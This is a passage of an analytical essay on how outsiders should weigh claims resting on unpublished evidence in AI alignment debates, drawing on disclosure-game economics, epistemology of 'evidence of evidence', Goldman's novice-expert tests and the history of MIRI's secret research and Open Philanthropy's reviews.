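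Kapoor and Narayanan gave Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as an example of a distorting incentive. They argued that while he was there, he had reason to talk up "scaling", the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data, because OpenAI needed to raise money. He then founded a start-up with much less capital and began saying that the data was running out. If his view of scaling followed his interests, an outsider could learn nothing about scaling from it. He may instead have changed his mind because the evidence changed, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

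TIME made a similar observation about Sutskever and his competitors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that the company would have "failed deeply" if it could not produce more powerful models. So both the insider who said that progress was continuing and the one who said that it had stalled had money at stake. Alexander's objection to Taylor also applies here, because an incentive gives an outsider reason to trust a speaker less but does not show that the opposite is true.

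Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, has proposed the firmest rule, that people should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until somebody can verify it independently. He reached this conclusion in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, after Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for general release. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman had called this a "terrifying warning sign". Newport replied that AI models had been finding such flaws for years, and that it was hard to tell how much better Mythos was while Anthropic kept it private.

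Newport's own article shows how hard the rule is to follow. To argue that Mythos was a modest advance, he compared its score on a security benchmark, 83.1 percent, with the 66.6 percent of an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic had supplied the score for Mythos, so he was giving the company's word some weight. He also relied too readily on another company's claims when he cited several reports that small, cheap models had found the same flaws. A reader pointed out that two of these reports described a single experiment by Aisle, a security company, which had shown the small models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. Aisle said in its write-up that the results were an upper bound on what those models could do in a fully autonomous search.

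### Debate and belief

The case for giving unpublished evidence no weight could establish either of two rules. Under the first, such evidence should not count in a public debate, so an insider cannot win with it and a critic need not answer it. Under the second, hearing about it should not change anyone's belief. Courts distinguish between the two when they exclude hearsay. A judge may stop a witness from repeating what an absent person told her, because nobody can cross-examine that person, and still privately think the statement is probably true.

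Most of the argument supports only the rule about debate. People in a debate test claims by trying to refute them, so a claim that nobody can refute has no place there. Outside a debate, people sensibly believe many things they could not refute, such as a friend's account of what she had for breakfast. It is also unfair to make a critic argue against evidence he has not seen, but he can reasonably decline to do so and still suspect that the insiders are right.

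Weak groups can use the same words as strong ones, which matters more for the rule in a debate than for the rule in forming a private opinion. A debate needs one rule for all speakers, since the participants disagree about which of them is honest. Someone forming a private opinion can use whatever he knows about the speaker, including how earlier claims turned out, but those earlier claims have to be relevant to the current one. When Pierson and Gibert reminded Thorstad that effective altruists had warned about pandemics before COVID-19, he replied that their distinctive warning was of pandemics that could end civilisation, and that COVID-19 was no evidence for that.

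Incentives are a reason to believe a speaker less, but they rarely justify ignoring her completely. Giving her appeal to unpublished reasons no weight assumes a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning that she would be just as likely to make it when her claim is false as when it is true. Few people are that indifferent to the truth. Suppose that a type of organisation cites unpublished reasons for 9 in 10 of its true claims and 6 in 10 of its false ones. The ratio is then 1.5, and an outsider who gave a claim a 10 percent chance should raise it to about 14 percent. That change is too small to settle a dispute, but it might matter to a donor or a regulator. The ratio can also fall below 1. If groups with good arguments nearly always publish them, an appeal to unpublished ones is evidence that the claim is false, and an outsider should lower its probability rather than leave it unchanged.

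Thorstad told his interviewers that a forecast is a mixture of truth, random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community. When something is very hard to predict and the forecasters all talk to one another, he argued, the mixture is nearly all noise and bias, and a listener who knows nothing else should "almost completely discount" it. This applies to published forecasts too, but a reader who can see the reasoning may spot a biased premise and correct for it, while someone who hears only the final number cannot. Thorstad applies the argument to himself and usually declines to give forecasts, because he expects people to take a philosopher's number more seriously than it deserves.

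As a rule about belief, giving unpublished evidence no weight goes further than Newport, Thorstad, or Kapoor and Narayanan do. Newport and Thorstad both write "almost" rather than calling for a total discount, and Newport's rule lasts only until someone verifies the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons for trusting insiders more as well as reasons for trusting them less.

Giving unpublished evidence no weight is a sound rule for debate, and it matters most when insiders want something from people who cannot see the evidence. One commenter in an online discussion of secret evidence argued that an organisation that wants new laws on the strength of secret information is making an extraordinary claim in a democracy, so the reasoning it does show should be above reproach, and it should invite trusted people who disagree with it to work with it. The rule does ignore the difficulty of an honest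 insider who cannot safely explain herself, but she remains free to act on her own belief. The effective altruist who told Thorstad that they could make do with his disbelief had accepted these terms, and gave up the debate while still holding the belief.

A participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay suggested that insiders could stay in the debate honestly by publishing their forecast and estimating how much of it rests on technical reasons they will not disclose. The rest would depend on reasons they will disclose, such as how often similar predictions have come true. Critics could then challenge the disclosed reasons, and everyone would know roughly how much of the forecast critics could not examine.

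## How much an outsider should discount

Keeping unpublished evidence out of a debate does not help people who must act on their beliefs, such as donors. This problem arose in December 2018, a month after MIRI announced its policy, in an annual review of AI safety charities that compared each organisation's output that year with its spending. MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, but it had published essentially nothing in 2018 apart from some blog posts and a few papers its researchers had co-written.

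The reviewer thought that if donors give money to anyone who says their work is important and has to stay secret, charlatans will take advantage of them. But if donors refuse, researchers have a financial reason to reveal ideas that ought to stay secret. An organisation may also be silent because its work is dangerous or because, in the reviewer's words, "we failed to produce anything publishable". The staff might enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and hoping that nobody finds out.

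The reviewer considered three ways donors could handle MIRI's secrecy and found none that worked. Donors could support only researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted, but the reviewer did not think MIRI or many other organisations met this standard. Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones, but if MIRI had arranged this, it had not told the reviewer. Waiting for publication might not help either, because the reviewer knew of something MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish that was still unpublished, and perhaps forgotten, eight years later.

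A donor who cannot find out which explanation is true can still estimate how probable each one is. On this middle view, appeals to unpublished evidence are weak evidence, and an outsider can work out roughly how weak. The discount is how much less weight he gives evidence because he cannot inspect it.

### From an appeal to a belief

The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 1,000 disputes in which insiders have an unpublished argument for a claim that a critic denies. The argument is good in 200 disputes and bad in 800, so an outsider who knows nothing else gives it a 20 percent chance of being good. Insiders appeal to the argument 90 percent of the time when it is good and 60 percent of the time when it is bad. The rate is lower for bad arguments because some insiders doubt them or dislike bluffing.

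The outsider therefore hears 180 appeals that rest on a good argument and 480 that rest on a bad one, so the probability that a given appeal rests on a good argument is 180 out of 660, or 0.27.

Now suppose the insiders show their argument to a confidential referee, a third party who reports a judgement on it without revealing the argument. She approves 80 percent of good arguments and 20 percent of bad ones, so she approves 144 of the 180 good arguments and 96 of the 480 bad ones. After her approval, the probability that the argument is good is 144 out of 240, or 0.60.

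The outsider mostly wants to know about the disputed claim, and a good argument for a claim does not guarantee that it is true. Say that the claim has a probability of 0.8 if the hidden argument is good and 0.4 if it is not. The results are then as follows:

| What the outsider knows | Probability that the argument is good | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an appeal | 0.20 | 0.48 |
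| Insiders appeal to the argument | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| The referee approves it | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| The referee does not approve it | 0.09 | 0.43 |

If the insiders published a good argument and the outsider recognised it as good, his belief in the claim would rise from 0.48 to 0.80. The appeal alone raises it about a tenth as much, and the appeal and the referee together raise it half as much.

The starting figure of 0.2 is a guess, but the appeal has a limited effect whatever the outsider believed beforehand. With the likelihood ratio of 1.5 in this example, an appeal raises the probability that the argument is good by at most about 0.10, and his belief in the claim by at most about 0.04.

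The likelihood ratio matters a great deal, and it varies from group to group. It is higher for a group that rarely cites hidden reasons, describes what it has and names a date for releasing it, because that group would risk more by bluffing than one that cites hidden reasons in every dispute.

The same test applies to the referee. If she is a friend of the insiders and approves 60 percent of bad arguments, an argument she approves has only a 0.33 probability of being good, even though she recognises good work as reliably as before. So an outsider should find out how often a referee has rejected work before deciding how much weight to give her endorsement.

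### What silence reveals

Before an outsider hears a group appeal to unpublished work, he has usually noticed that the group has not published, and that silence is also evidence. Economists study such evidence with disclosure games, models in which one party chooses whether to reveal verifiable information and a second party draws conclusions if the first stays silent.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result in 1981. Suppose that a sender draws a whole number from 1 to 5 and can either show it or say nothing. A receiver then guesses the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. A sender with a 5 will show it. Silence then means a number from 1 to 4, which averages 2.5, so senders with a 3 or a 4 do better by showing theirs. After that, silence means a 1 or a 2, so a sender with a 2 shows it as well. In the end only senders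 with a 1 stay silent, and a receiver who understands the game guesses 1 when shown nothing.

This result assumes that publishing has no downside for the sender and that everyone knows the sender can publish, so it may not hold for alignment research. If it did, an outsider could conclude that unpublished work is worthless.

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia dropped the first assumption and supposed that disclosure harms the holder, for example by helping competitors. Suppose the quality of a piece of research is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and publishing harms the holder as much as a fall of c in the outsider's estimate of that quality. The holder publishes only if quality exceeds the outsider's estimate after silence by more than c, which works out to quality above 2c. If c is 0.1, research below 0.2 stays hidden, and the outsider should estimate its average quality at 0.1. If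 c is 0.25, everything below 0.5 stays hidden, and the estimate is 0.25. A laboratory with a real commercial reason for secrecy therefore deserves a higher estimate than one without, but the estimate should still be well below the average for all research.

Ronald Dye dropped the second assumption in 1985. In his model, outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. A research group that cannot publish, perhaps because its work is too dangerous, is in the same mathematical position as Dye's manager with no news.

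Call the probability that a group is unable to publish q, and suppose for now that it has nothing to do with quality. Call the outsider's estimate of quality after silence s. A group that is able to publish will do so if the quality of its work is above s, because it then looks better than it would by staying silent. The outsider therefore meets two kinds of silent group:

- Groups that could not publish make up a share q of all groups, and the average quality of their work is 1/2.
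- Groups that could have published, but whose work falls below s, make up a share (1 − q)s, and the average quality of their work is s/2.

The estimate has to equal the average over both kinds:

s = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)s × s/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)s]

Multiplying out gives (1 − q)s² + 2qs − q = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

s = √q / (1 + √q)

If every group can publish, q is 0 and so is the estimate, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's result. If a quarter of groups cannot publish, the estimate is 1/3. It reaches 1/2, the average for all research, only when q is 1 and nobody can publish. The probability that a silent group could not publish is √q, so when q is 1/4, half of the silent groups could have published but chose to hide poor work.

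Much of the disagreement between insiders and critics could come from different estimates of q, the share of alignment results that are too dangerous to publish. Someone who puts q at 81 percent should estimate the quality of a silent group's work at 0.47, slightly below average, while someone who puts q at 4 percent should estimate it at 0.17. Both are interpreting the silence correctly given their estimates of q, and they will keep disagreeing until they compare those estimates.

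### Whether better work is more dangerous

Insiders can reply that the best research is the research that has to stay hidden, because only a deep idea about how minds work might help someone build one. On this view, outsiders should think more highly of research that is withheld.

In the disclosure game, the average quality of hidden work, s, can never be higher than the average for all research. Groups publish only work whose quality is above s and keep quiet about the rest. The overall average is a weighted average of this published work and the hidden work, so it can't be below s. This holds however closely danger and quality are correlated.

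The reply does justify a smaller penalty for silence, as an example shows. Suppose the probability that a piece of work is too dangerous to publish equals its quality, so that the best work is almost always dangerous and the worst almost never. Half of all work is then dangerous, and that half has an average quality of 2/3. The estimate after silence is about 0.48, compared with 0.41 if half of all work were dangerous regardless of quality. The link between danger and quality removes most of the penalty, but the estimate stays below 0.5 because groups with poor and harmless work are silent too.

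This reasoning assumes that the outsider knows roughly how often groups are unable to publish, and that the groups know how good their own work is. The second assumption may fail for an argument that nobody has written down. If the groups cannot tell their good work from their bad, an outsider learns less from both their silence and their confidence.

The most important assumption is that the holder wants to impress the outsider. Suppose instead that a group does not care what outsiders think, and publishes everything that is safe, including its failures. Its hidden work is then all dangerous and, if danger equals quality, as in the example above, has an average quality of 2/3. In that case, learning that a result is hidden should raise an outsider's estimate of its quality. MIRI did not publish everything that was safe, although its admirers could say that it resembled this group in accepting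 that its policy would put off donors and recruits. By its own account, it also withheld half-formed ideas because explaining them took time, and these were probably worse than average.

A person who cites hidden work to win an argument wants to impress someone, so the assumption fits appeals better than secrecy in general. The outsider learns more from the appeal than from the silence alone only if people with bad arguments are reluctant to bluff, as some were in the example of the 1,000 disputes. The 0.2 in that example also has to be the outsider's estimate after he has allowed for the silence. Otherwise he would count the appeal in the insiders' favor without counting their failure to publish against them.

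### Whether people are sceptical enough

Real audiences reason less carefully than this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders had private information and receivers had to act on whatever the senders disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, rather than disclosing everything as Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

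The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many of those beliefs were wrong. Without repeated feedback, receivers were not sceptical enough about information that senders withheld.

The disclosure game shows roughly how much this mistake matters. Suppose that a quarter of groups cannot publish, and that outsiders ignore silence and keep assuming that unpublished work is of average quality, 0.5. Groups that can publish will then hide everything below 0.5, and unpublished work will actually average 0.35. The outsiders overestimate it by 0.15 and also see less research than they would if they were more suspicious.

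Laboratory games differ from disputes about superhuman AI in that players have no reputations to protect and nobody withholds a number because it is dangerous. The finding about feedback carries over better than the rest, because outsiders in alignment disputes get very little feedback. A receiver in a laboratory can learn within minutes what a sender was hiding, but someone who took MIRI's silence in 2018 as a good sign might wait years to find out whether it was, and will never find out if the work stays unpublished. So an outsider who thinks a silent group is probably about average should suspect that he has not discounted enough.

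### Evidence that there is evidence

Some philosophers would object to discounting this heavily, because learning that someone has evidence for a claim seems to be a reason to believe it. Richard Feldman's 2007 slogan for this was "evidence of evidence is evidence." He was writing about religious disagreement, in which a believer and an atheist may each have a private insight that they cannot put into words. Each knows that the other has one, so neither can ignore it just because it is someone else's. An insider with an unpublished argument could object in the same way to a critic who gives it no weight.

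The slogan that evidence of evidence is evidence is false as a general rule. Fitelson (2011) shows this with a playing card in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*. Someone draws a card at random from a full deck, and John knows which card it is. You learn only that it is black. This raises the probability that John knows it is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If he does know this, he has conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. So you have evidence that John has evidence for an ace. But you have no evidence for an ace yourself, because 2 of the 26 black cards are aces, the same proportion as 4 in 52.

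Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, reply that the example depends on singling out one piece of evidence. Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John knows it to be the ace of spades, but rules out his knowing it to be the ace of hearts, so the existence of *some* conclusive evidence for an ace is no more likely than before. They think the principle worth defending is about whether any evidence exists, whatever it is and whoever has it. This version also fits appeals to unpublished work better, because the outsider does not know what the hidden argument is.

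Even Tal and Comesaña's version needs an exception. The statement "there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it did not rain" guarantees that there is evidence of rain, but it also rules out rain. They therefore add a condition about defeaters, which are facts that cancel the support that evidence would otherwise give. Whether this repairs the principle is still in dispute. Moretti, in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, argues that the repaired version is also false. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks this objection fails but offers another that he thinks succeeds.

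An outsider can ask about the likelihood ratio directly, without waiting for the philosophers to agree, but the idea of a defeater is still useful to him. Suppose a laboratory mentions an unpublished experiment that supports its view of alignment, and he then learns that the laboratory ran twenty such experiments and the other nineteen came out the other way. He has found no flaw in the experiment, but it no longer supports the laboratory's view. A critic who is told of a single unpublished result should therefore ask how many similar experiments the laboratory ran.

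The card game also shows how little it can mean to say that evidence exists. Whatever card is drawn, John will have a true statement that makes an ace at least 80 percent likely. If he sees the seven of hearts, for example, he will know that the card is either an ace or the seven of hearts. Someone who knew only that would count five possible cards, four of them aces. But because John will have such a statement whatever the card is, learning that he has one leaves the probability of an ace at 1 in 13. Similarly, an organisation with a large body of internal work can nearly always find something in it that supports its position. When it says it has such support, an outsider should believe it but hardly change his mind about the position.

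### Choosing whom to believe

The likelihood ratio depends on who is speaking, so the outsider needs some way to judge people whose work he cannot assess. Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagreed. He accepted that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but argued that the novice can sometimes have reasons of his own for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He listed five places to look for them:

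1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. whether other experts agree
3. what others think of the experts' competence, including their formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

According to Goldman, a novice who can't fully follow the arguments can still notice when one expert answers every objection and her rival leaves some unanswered. He can treat this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. An insider whose answer is secret will do badly on this test even if she is honest and right, so an outsider should rely on the test less if he thinks such insiders are common.

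An outsider can easily count the experts who agree but misjudge how much their agreement shows. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers repeat it, even if the guru is usually right. A further expert's agreement adds weight only if she would be more likely to agree with her colleague when he is right than when he is wrong. That could be because she ran her own experiment, or because she listened to his reasons and looked hard for objections.

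In the example of the 1,000 disputes, suppose that a second insider reads the argument, judges it for herself and, like the first, endorses 90 percent of good arguments and 60 percent of bad ones. If both endorse it, the probability that it is good rises from 0.27 to 0.36. If she endorses it only because she trusts her colleague, the probability stays at 0.27, however many others do the same. When several members of an organisation vouch for an unpublished result, an outsider should therefore ask which of them have examined it and whether any of them has ever rejected one.

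Goldman thought experts' interests were among the easier things for a novice to find out. He cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to study drugs that are more likely to work, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a reader who hears that a company-funded study avoided an unfavourable conclusion learns little, since 95 percent of them do. These were also published studies, which other scientists could examine. Goldman also warned that a whole research community can exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to attract money, in which case asking other members does not help.

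Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all. Novices can sometimes check whether an expert's earlier answers were right, even if they couldn't tell at the time, because a statement can be out of a novice's reach at one time and within it later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. Outsiders can apply this test to MIRI and the laboratories where their hidden work has since become public. They cannot apply it directly to a prediction that superhuman AI will kill everyone, because nobody would be left to check it, so they have to use shorter-term predictions and judge how relevant those are.

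Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use these tests to find out whom to trust in the first place. A well-prepared advocate for an industry can seem to win a debate against a genuine expert. Agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent, but scientists constantly depend on one another, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell healthy dependence from herding. Levy accepts that people use tests like Goldman's and can gain knowledge from them. But he thinks they use them to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts with untrustworthy sources will end up trusting more of them.

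This is a serious problem for people outside the alignment field. A reader who already respects Yudkowsky will take his colleagues' agreement as confirmation, while one who respects Thorstad will take it as a sign of a closed community. The objection has less force against track records if the prediction was clear and the result is plain to everyone. It also supports using confidential referees whom the critics already trust, since a referee chosen by insiders can persuade only people already inclined to believe the insiders.

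### Funding without following

In a 2022 online forum discussion, one participant proposed resolving the donor's dilemma by separating two kinds of trust. People who had shown real insight in public could receive something like academic tenure and then work in secret without justifying themselves to donors. But nobody would adopt their opinions or follow their instructions when these rested on unshared work. The participant called such researchers "sorcerers" and thought it quite reasonable to trust someone to do good work within a small circle while refusing to let that person's hidden beliefs direct everyone else.

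The invented example shows why this is coherent. After the appeal, the hidden argument had a 0.27 probability of being good. That is enough to justify a grant if good work would be worth about four times the grant, and donors to research often accept worse odds. The outsider's belief in the disputed claim had risen only from 0.48 to 0.51, which is no reason for him to change his plans. A donor can lose only the grant, whereas people who reorganise their lives or a country's laws around a hidden argument can lose much more if it is wrong.

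Another participant did not object to tenure but wanted outsiders to be much more sceptical about the secrets. Many people in AI claim to have important secrets, and many of them have fairly impressive achievements. This participant thought that, without further evidence, an outsider should put the chance that a particular researcher's secrets are enough to produce AGI at about zero. The researcher could supply evidence by demonstrating what the secret makes possible, having a third party assess it in confidence, or doing public work that is impressive in the same way the secret is supposed to be.

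The proposal answers half of the dilemma that the charity reviewer described. Researchers would no longer have to reveal hazards to get paid, and a charlatan would have to produce good public work first. However, donors would grant tenure for work done before a researcher went silent, so they could not tell if the secret work later stopped being good. Universities take the same risk with professors, but professors go on publishing. It may also be hard to fund researchers without deferring to them, because money and status tend to come together, and people will probably ask the advice of a researcher whom donors support for life.

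In the MIRI employee's story about the Space Shuttle, the Soviet Union did the opposite and acted on a supposed hidden reason that did not exist. The history partly supports this story. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, the Soviet leadership approved its own shuttle, Buran, on 17 February 1976, and the decree's first aim was to counter the military use of space by "the likely adversary". Yuri Mozzhorin, who had directed the country's leading space research institute, recalled in 1995 that its studies had found no cost savings in the American design. The institute concluded that the Shuttle had a military goal, probably to carry experimental laser and particle-beam weapons into orbit and bring them back for adjustment.

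It is unclear, though, whether Mozzhorin's institute finished those studies before the decree. The Pentagon's public plan to become an important customer for the Shuttle also gave the Soviets reason for concern. Nearly everything known about the decision comes from memoirs and the partial histories of the organisations involved.

A more dramatic version of the story wrongly credits the decision to a study by two Soviet mathematicians, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, which their institute first printed nine days after the decree. They concluded that the Shuttle could dive into the atmosphere and drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. As The Space Review's *Target Moscow* explains, they too noticed that the Shuttle would not be cheaper than ordinary rockets, and they described its civilian missions as "good cover". They did not address the fact that its cargo doors were on top and could not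 open during re-entry.

The Space Review's simpler explanation for the bad economic case is that the Americans were deceiving themselves. An outsider who finds the public argument for a claim weak has the same two possibilities to consider. The insiders may be holding back a better argument, or the weak one may have convinced them. Buran took up a significant part of the Soviet space budget for about a decade. It made one short, uncrewed flight in November 1988, and the programme ended in 1992.

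## How MIRI's unpublished work has fared

People disagree about how much an appeal to unpublished evidence is worth partly because they make different guesses about how much hidden work is sound. Those who ask for trust think most of it is, while those who give such appeals no weight suspect that little of it is. The example of the 1,000 disputes assumed 20 percent. Outsiders can do a bit better than guess about MIRI's work, because MIRI has published some of what it once kept private and given up on some of the rest, so they can apply Goldman's test of track records.

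### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose executive director was Holden Karnofsky, tried to judge MIRI's research before deciding how much to give it. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. All five belonged to "Agent Foundations", its programme of theoretical work on how an idealised reasoner should think and decide. Three were finished papers and one was a draft. The last, which Open Philanthropy called Result 5, was available only as an in-person presentation by MIRI.

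Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand what MIRI's agenda had to do with making AI safe.

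Both groups of reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student might produce about as much in one to three years without supervision, and substantially more with it. The advisers also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial to reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly to recognize MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem.

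The individual reviews varied more than this summary suggests. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people had the background to start the project in the first paper, which built software for reasoning about chains of programs that check one another's proofs. A reviewer of another paper, on learning from delayed feedback, thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two.

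Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published forecasts he had sent to Open Philanthropy before the review. For each paper he had estimated the chance that outside reviewers would think it good, bad or "meh":

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, on software that reasons about proofs | 10% | 65% | 25% | The one outside reviewer called it an important milestone |
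| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence*, on probabilities for mathematical statements | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence*, on learning from delayed feedback | 8% | 57% | 35% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed, and one found gaps in the main proof |

Soares was right about the last two papers and too pessimistic about the first. He had written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers called the delayed-feedback result incorrect. When a reviewer found the gaps in the proof, Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications.

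The forecasts show that Soares had a fair idea of how outsiders would see the work, but someone whose research really was unimpressive could have made the same forecasts, so they do not show that the work was better than it looked. MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to talk with its researchers. If that was true, poor reviews were about equally likely either way and revealed little about MIRI's progress. The warm review of the first paper is a reason to doubt MIRI's claim, because that reviewer recognised good work without any long conversation.

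### Lewis's objection

Soares said that MIRI chose its problems by mathematical intuition, and that the reasoning behind such intuitions was very hard to convey. He hoped outsiders would find the intuitions easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving its problems or failing to. Like SIAI's supporters in 2010, he relied on an argument that nobody had fully written down, but he did say what would test it.

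Gregory Lewis, a critic involved in effective altruism, wrote in an online discussion of the review that he struggled to imagine a fairer hearing. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had put in his 100 hours. Lewis wrote that blaming the reviewers' lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought that a mistaken research direction, or simply not much good research, better explained the reviews.

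In his answer, Soares took much of the blame. Early on, he and Dewey had discussed what specific way an advanced AI would fail if its programmers did not understand a given topic. Soares had tried to answer these questions directly, when he should have explained that MIRI mostly did not choose its research that way. Halfway through the review, Dewey wrote up what he had understood so far, and Soares found that it was quite different from what he thought he had conveyed.

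Soares also thought the reviewers had judged the wrong achievement. MIRI's researchers had finished the proof in the delayed-feedback paper in less than a week, and he agreed that it was easy. He was impressed instead that his colleague Scott Garrabrant had identified two natural ways of reasoning about mathematics and noticed that they did not fit together. He told Lewis that a donor who disliked risk was right to wait for clearer success.

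This explains how a well-disposed reader could spend 100 hours on a sound argument and remain unconvinced. But Soares also admitted that he had not sufficiently clarified several of the concepts in his own head, so some of what Dewey failed to grasp was not yet clear to Soares either.

### Logical induction

Result 5 had no outside reviewer in 2016, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it only to Dewey and Christiano, who each reviewed it for Open Philanthropy. MIRI thought it was more impressive than its earlier work. Although both reviewers had seen the result, Open Philanthropy replied that it would remain substantially uncertain about this until it could examine a written version.

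The result was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Standard probability theory is poorly suited to this. The definition of π settles whether its 10^100th decimal digit is 7, so under the standard theory that statement has a probability of either 0 or 1, but nobody can work out which, and a sensible person would say about 1 in 10.

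A reasoner that could give such answers would have to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of the ten possible digits never add up to more than 1. It would also have to notice patterns, such as each digit turning up about equally often in the part of π that people have computed. MIRI had published a method for each ability in April 2016, in the papers on inductive coherence and delayed feedback, but the simple versions of the two methods were incompatible. Logical induction provides both abilities at once.

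The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by imitating a market. It treats each statement as a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, sets a price for every ticket, and revises the prices each day. A ticket's price is the probability the algorithm gives the statement. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that the algorithm can set prices so that no trader whose strategy a computer can run reasonably fast makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

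Both abilities follow from this. If tickets betting that unknown digits are 7 stayed at 50 cents, a trader who had noticed the pattern could keep selling them and grow rich, so the prices must move towards 10 cents. If the ten tickets for a single digit cost more than $1 in total, a trader could profit by selling the whole set. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but its inventors wanted to show that such reasoning was possible in principle.

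MIRI published "Logical Induction" in September 2016. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of the paper by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

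On balance, the opinions of Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also did not say how many researchers it had asked for a review, and one enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if many other researchers had already been unimpressed.

MIRI was therefore justified in thinking well of its unpublished result, and a qualified outsider agreed once it was in print. The critics also complained that this kind of mathematics would do little to make AI safe, and the theorem's quality does not resolve that objection. The objection has grown stronger since, because the most capable AI systems have come from deep learning, the area where the advisers thought MIRI's work was least likely to be useful.

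Lewis had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not rate MIRI's research more highly, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI. Lewis wrote that he was "wiser, albeit poorer" and took some comfort that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. Such a bet is a useful way for critics and supporters to test their confidence, because neither man needed to see any unpublished work to settle it. However, it measured only whether Open Philanthropy's opinion had changed, and that change depended largely on one reviewer.

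### The research that began in 2017

The private research covered by MIRI's 2018 policy began in 2017. MIRI's leaders were most excited about this work and expanded the organisation to pursue it. At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff within two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February. Outsiders' main evidence that the work was going well was MIRI's willingness to spend money on it.

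In a December fundraising post, MIRI (2019) told donors that it remained excited about these directions. Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. As an example of the kind of thing that gave him this sense, he described noticing that order theory, a branch of mathematics about how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed at how long he had spent clearing up his own confusion, because he had expected exciting results sooner, but he still expected them "reasonably soon".

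A year later, MIRI (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it their main focus. He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, though he still had some hope for the theory. They stopped partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new projects.

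This announcement is easier to believe than the favourable report of 2019, because an organisation that depends on donors has little reason to exaggerate its failures. But MIRI reported the failure without describing the work, so other researchers could not tell which ideas to avoid or whether Soares had given up too soon.

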